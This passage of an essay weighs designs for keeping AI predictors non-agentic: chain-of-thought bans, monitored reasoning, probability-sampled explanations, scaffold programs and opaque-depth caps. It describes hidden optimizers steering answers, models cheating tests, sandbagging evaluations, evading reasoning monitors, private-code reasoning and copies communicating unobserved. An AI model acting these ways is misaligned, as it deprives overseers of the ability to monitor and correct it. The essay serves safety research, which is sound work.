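But hypothetical questions can give an AI a different kind of freedom in how it answers. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X. If X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, so any answer is consistent with the training objective. A question that assumes the AI has no influence could have this problem if the rest of it contradicts that assumption. Bengio and colleagues would therefore reject questions with impossible or extremely unlikely premises.

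They also suggest using a second instance of the predictor to judge whether revealing an answer could cause harm. That might catch an honest mistake about the consequences, but it would be a much weaker check on a hidden goal, since a second instance with the same weights would have the same goal. A simple bias in those weights could persist without any internal search, so finding no search in the predictor would not rule out such a bias.

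## What could a designer do instead of a full ban?

A designer can keep the intermediate steps readable without letting the predictor write free-form text. The most promising way is to have a fixed program split a question into parts, send each part to the predictor separately and combine the answers in ordinary code. This works even under a full ban on chain-of-thought, because the predictor never receives its own output as input. However, it takes many more calls to the predictor, and the program and predictor together may amount to an agent.

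| Design | Route to agency it closes | Pressure to search internally | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban with a shallow network | The model's own text, and loops in its activations | Strongest, with little room for long chains | Accuracy on hard questions |
| Written steps that people or monitors read | None, but readers may catch a plan | Weaker on tasks that require writing | Limits on how developers can train the model |
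| Explanations sampled by probability | Reward for whichever text scores best | Some, because training absorbs part of the search | Many samples per answer |
| Search program outside the network | Free text that can carry a goal forward | Weaker if the program also runs in training | Many calls, and errors that multiply |
| Cap on opaque serial depth | Long hidden chains, including loops | Unchanged, but with limited room | Some efficient architectures |

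### One forecast in three designs

Suppose someone asks in January whether a regulator will approve a reactor by June, and approval depends largely on whether the safety review finishes by April. A good forecaster puts the chance that the review finishes in time at 60%, the chance of approval if it does at 80%, and the chance of approval if it doesn't at 10%. The chance of approval by June is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52%.

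Under a full ban, the network receives the question and returns 52% after one forward pass. If it computed its answer from the two cases, the 60%, 80% and 10% existed only as patterns in its activations, and people would need probes and interventions to find them. It may instead have matched the question to similar ones in its training data.

If the model can write its steps freely, it might write that the review has two open items and a 60% chance of finishing by April, then go on to the two cases. Anyone with access to the text can check these figures. But the model also reads them, along with any sentence that happens to sound like the worried chief engineer.

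A search program written by people sends three questions to the predictor, each to a fresh copy. The first is whether the review will finish by April, and the other two are about approval if it does and if it doesn't. No copy sees another's answer. The program does the multiplication and keeps a record, so if the forecast turns out badly, people can see which of the three judgements was wrong.

In all three designs, the network computes the 60% in its hidden activations. Readable steps make each hidden judgement smaller but can't remove it.

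### When a full ban is still reasonable

Outsiders can check a full ban from the architecture and the output format, without interpreting any text. A ban suits narrow jobs, such as deciding whether a message contains a password, where written steps would add little.

Combining the ban with a shallow network leaves less room for hidden chains of reasoning, but it also makes the system less capable, as it did in the chess models of Ruoss and colleagues. A shallow network can still run a wide search a few moves deep, and with chain-of-thought banned, there is no text in which anyone could notice the search.

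### Letting people read the steps

Korbak and colleagues, who make the main case for readable reasoning, give two reasons to expect a model's plan to misbehave to show up in its text. On hard enough tasks, the model has to write out its reasoning because the work doesn't fit in its activations. On easier tasks, it may do so anyway out of habit. Models that cheat in tests have often written things like "Let's hack" beforehand.

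Only the first reason gives much assurance, since training can change a habit. But that reason applies to fewer tasks as models get better at reasoning in a single pass, and some harmful actions need little reasoning.

This design therefore detects agency but doesn't prevent it. It should reduce the pressure towards hidden search on tasks that are easier to do in writing. But developers can bring that pressure back by penalising long reasoning or rewarding text that looks harmless. Korbak and colleagues warn that a penalty on length may lead a model to leave out important steps, and that training the text directly may make it a less faithful record. They also think some training of this kind might make models safer, so they don't recommend forbidding it.

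The strongest objection is that the written steps may have little to do with the answer. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, tested this by replacing the activations at the written steps with activations from a run without those steps. They measured how much this lowered the log probability of a reference answer, and compared it with the same replacement at random positions elsewhere:

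score = (drop at the steps − drop elsewhere) / (drop at the steps + drop elsewhere).

If the drops are 3 and 1, the score is 0.5. A score of zero means the steps mattered no more than other text. Four of the eight questions scored zero, including both factual questions. The highest score, 0.56, came from a logic problem that the model got wrong. Eight questions on a model with half a billion parameters prove very little, but the larger puzzle experiment by Yu and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

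Newer models may also be harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is much harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models, for reasons that are still unclear.

A designer who relies on this approach should test it against a model that is trying to hide something. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) outlines one such test. Evaluators give the model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and ask it to complete both without alerting a monitor that reads its reasoning. At first they only instruct the model to do this, but later they train it to evade the monitor. Without that training, a model that deliberately underperforms on the test could make the monitor look better than it is.

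### Sampling explanations by their probability

Developers usually train written reasoning with rewards for correct answers, and the model may then settle on whatever kind of text earns the most. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, instead treat the written steps as an uncertain explanation Z that links a question X to its answer Y. The probability of the answer is a sum over every possible explanation:

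p(Y | X) = Σ p(Z | X) · p(Y | X, Z), summed over Z.

There are too many possible texts to add up, so the model is trained to sample from them. An explanation's score is p(Z | X) · p(Y | X, Z), the probability that the original language model, given question X, would write explanation Z and then give the right answer Y. The training objective, which comes from generative flow networks, teaches the model to write each explanation with a probability proportional to its score. If there are only three possible explanations and they score 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the model should write them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, whereas a model that maximised the score would always write the first.

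An explanation still scores higher if it leads to the right answer. But one good explanation doesn't displace the others, and averaging over several makes the final answer depend less on any one of them.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on addition and subtraction with a 6-billion-parameter model and a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time, so the model had to plan the order of the calculations. They trained the model on 1,000 problems with three or four numbers, only 50 of which came with worked solutions.

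| Training method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | 72% | 20% | 13% |
| Maximising the score | 31% | 14% | 6% |
| Sampling in proportion to the score | 95% | 75% | 41% |

The model that maximised the score produced high-scoring text that didn't contain valid instructions for the calculator. The scores were a poor guide to good reasoning, and this became a bigger problem as training pushed harder towards the highest ones. A predictor that learned to choose its text for the effect it would have could go wrong in a similar way, so avoiding this pressure is a safety benefit. But the largest model in these experiments had 6 billion parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that finding good explanations for complex problems remains unsolved.

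The method doesn't remove the reward for hidden computation. According to *Proof Flow* (2024), a preliminary study that applies it to formal proofs, training reduces the need for repeated sampling at run time. A model that once needed a hundred attempts to find a good explanation might then write one immediately. It could do this by recognising familiar kinds of problem or by searching internally, and neither study examined the network's activations to determine which.

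The explanations are also still ordinary text, and the score measures how likely the text is, not whether it is true, so the chief engineer's plea could keep turning up. The Explainer that Bengio and colleagues describe is meant to avoid this by proposing only claims that are true or false, such as "the review will finish by April". The system then samples whether the claim is true, using the predictor's own 60% probability. The claim would come out true in about six of ten samples, and averaging six forecasts of 80% with four of 10% gives 52%. The training objective penalises probabilities that contradict one another, so an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should raise the error.

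They accept that a hidden optimizer could still develop in the predictor's weights and produce coherent explanations while it steers the answers that matter for safety. Their defence is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their training error, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Nobody can calculate either number in practice.

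Bengio and colleagues suggest that R is tiny by describing a guardrail that would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users before it caused a particular harm. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that this is only an illustration and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence is doubtful in the case that worries people, because one simple bias in the weights could cause all 10,000 errors. The chance of all of them would then be the chance of that bias, which could be far higher.

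### Moving the search into a program

Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs into a scaffold, code that calls the predictor and decides what to do with its answers. Because the Explainer is a trained network, it could leave out the one statement that would reveal a danger. A stricter designer could replace the Explainer with questions that people write in advance.

A program like this leaves very little room for self-conditioning. Suppose it chooses each new question from a list of four, based on the last answer. That choice can carry at most two bits from one query to the next, while one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 17 bits. A page of free text has hundreds of tokens in which to preserve a goal.

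It should also reduce the pressure towards hidden search, since Hubinger and colleagues expect a network to gain less from learning to search when programmers supply the search. But the program has to run during training too. If developers train the predictor to answer whole questions directly and add the program only afterwards, training will already have rewarded whatever internal search helped. Even when the program runs during training, some pressure may remain, as Leela's look-ahead suggests.

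The number of calls grows quickly. A program that considers three developments at each of six stages has to call the predictor on 1,092 developments (3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729). Errors can also build up. If approval requires six steps that each have a 90% chance, the overall chance is 53%, but a predictor that puts each step at 85% gives 38%.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) measured how well current models' separate judgements fit together. He gave seven models short sets of records, such as an inspection log, and asked for the probability of an event directly. In separate queries, he asked for the parts from which a program could calculate the same probability. GPT-6.1 Sol's two answers differed by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Other models did much worse on claims that joined several facts and came with only verbal evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5's average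 gap on these was 0.80 in log odds, which is the difference between 50% and 69%.

When Gemini 3.8 Flash's calculated and direct answers differed widely, the calculated one was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error in such cases. So splitting up a question doesn't guarantee a better forecast, though it does make the steps readable.

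However, a program could compare the two answers and refer cases with large gaps to a person, because in all seven models, answers with large gaps had errors at least twice as large as those with small gaps. The models in this test could reason in writing before every answer, so the results may look better than those of a predictor that has only one pass per judgement.

The main objection to a search program is that it may reintroduce agency. A program that finds the action that would best achieve a goal and then carries it out is an agent, even if the predictor inside it has no goals. Bengio and colleagues say that their whole system may be agentic.

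This can happen even in a program that only publishes forecasts. When a forecast is self-fulfilling, more than one answer can be accurate, so the scaffold has to choose. Bengio and colleagues allow, for example, a rule that publishes the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. The system then chooses an answer for its effects, which is the behaviour they wanted to keep out of the predictor, but the rule is now written in code. They require every such rule to be explicit and audited. Auditing a written rule is easier than finding the same preference in a network's weights, but it protects people only if somebody does the audit and nobody quietly extends the program.

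### Limiting the depth instead of the text

A designer could also allow written steps and limit the computation between them. Redwood Research's two documents from 2026 provide most of what such a limit would need, although they ask companies to measure and disclose opaque serial depth and don't propose a fixed cap. For a standard transformer with L layers, D numbers per token and T tokens, their estimate is roughly

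depth = L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17), with each logarithm rounded up.

In a network with 100 layers, 16,384 numbers per token and room for about a million tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 14 + 20 + 17 = 93 steps.

| Network | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Original | 9,300 |
| Twice as many numbers per token | 9,700 |
| Twice as many layers, or the same layers run twice | 18,600 |
| 1,000 unreadable vectors fed back before each answer | 9.3 million |

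Redwood Research finds no open model with written reasoning above 17,000. A cap at that level would allow today's open models and rule out the last two rows of the table. It would reduce accuracy only slightly now, but developers would have to give up designs that gain efficiency from loops.

The main weakness of a depth cap appears in the second row, where doubling the width gives the network roughly four times as many parameters but adds only about 4% to its depth. The definition also allows a circuit of up to 10²⁶ gates, so a cap would hardly restrict a wide but shallow search.

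The measure has other gaps. Redwood Research counts text as readable if the model first learned to produce it from human writing, even if later training made it illegible. A model that reasoned in a private code could therefore stay under the cap. Several copies of a model could also share stored activations, which would let them communicate unobserved while adding little depth. By contrast, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high figure from long chains of trivial calculations, which Redwood Research considers a flaw in the definition.

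For these reasons, Redwood Research wants companies to report more than depth. It asks for regular evidence on how well monitors can read their models' reasoning, and for a published policy on how they trade performance against readability. Outside experts would check the claims, if necessary by interviewing employees instead of inspecting the architecture. The reports would also cover internal models at least as capable as the best public models were six months earlier, partly because a company can more easily abandon an architecture before building products on it.

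A depth limit would also work well alongside a search program. The program makes the steps between judgements readable, and the limit stops a developer from making up for a weak predictor by looping its activations thousands of times within each judgement.
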